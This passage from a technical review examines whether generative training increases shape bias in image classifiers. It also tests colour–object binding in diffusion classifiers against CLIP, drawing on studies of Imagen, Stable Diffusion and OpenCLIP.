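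The comparison is weakest at α = 1, where training is purely generative. The network never learns which output belongs to which label, so its class decisions are close to meaningless, and its poor results on tests that need them are not evidence against generative learning. The glossiness and similarity tests avoid this problem because they use the network's internal features. In the ImageNet tests, the networks also worked on images compressed by a pretrained encoder, not on pixels.

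The group also altered the conflict images, moving each one in small steps toward higher probability under the network's own p(x). This made the network choose the shape more often when α was 0.3 or above, but had almost no effect at α = 0. They think this shows that generative training favours images with a coherent overall shape. A simpler possibility is that the steps smooth the image. Blurring also raises the likelihood in diffusion models, and removing texture raises shape bias even in OpenCLIP.

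The matched comparison shows that generative training increases shape bias, but not why. The training may teach the network about whole objects, or just make it rely less on high frequencies. A tester could distinguish these explanations by applying the same series of blurs to the test images of all 11 networks. If blurring raised the discriminative network's shape bias to the level that generative training produces, a preference for low frequencies would be enough to explain the difference.

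### Labels that differ only in a relation

If a model correctly labels faded, blurred or retextured photographs, some of the information that distinguishes the labels has survived the alteration. The model may be relying on a coarse outline, which is often enough to tell a car from a dog, so correct labels don't establish that it represents objects and their parts. A test provides stronger evidence of this when a preference for low frequencies doesn't help the model choose between the labels.

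Clark and Jaini rendered scenes of two simple objects and had models pick the matching prompt from a pair, such as "a yellow sphere and a gray cube" and the same phrase with the colours swapped. Both prompts name the same colours and shapes, so a model has to connect each colour to the right object. Imagen was correct every time, Stable Diffusion 85% of the time and CLIP 54%, which is close to guessing. When the prompts paired a colour with a position, Imagen reached 72%, while Stable Diffusion and CLIP were near chance.

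Imagen's accuracy fell to 73% when the prompts described only one of the objects, such as "a yellow sphere" or "a gray sphere", and it often chose the prompt with the colour of the larger object. The score adds up errors over the whole picture, so a prompt that gives the right colour for a large area can get the best score even if it attaches the colour to the wrong shape. Imagen also uses a different text encoder from CLIP, which may account for some of its advantage.

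*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar et al., 2026) controlled for the text encoder by comparing Stable Diffusion 2 with an OpenCLIP model that has the same one. Each model was shown two fruits and had to identify the colour of one. With natural colours, the diffusion classifier wrongly chose the other fruit's colour 64% of the time, against 87% for OpenCLIP. With unnatural colours, such as an orange strawberry, the two were almost equally accurate, at 61.5% and 61.9%. The diffusion classifier's advantage therefore depended on the fruits having their typical colours, and did not reflect a generally better ability to connect colours with objects.

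The diffusion classifier was also more easily misled by object size, word order in the prompt, and changes to the background. The background result seems to conflict with Waterbirds, where generative training reduced reliance on backgrounds. However, the Waterbirds models learned from the same photographs, while Fathi and colleagues compared two pretrained models that differ in more than their objective. A better binding test would use two objects of equal size, in colours equally common for both, and measure the denoising error separately for each object.
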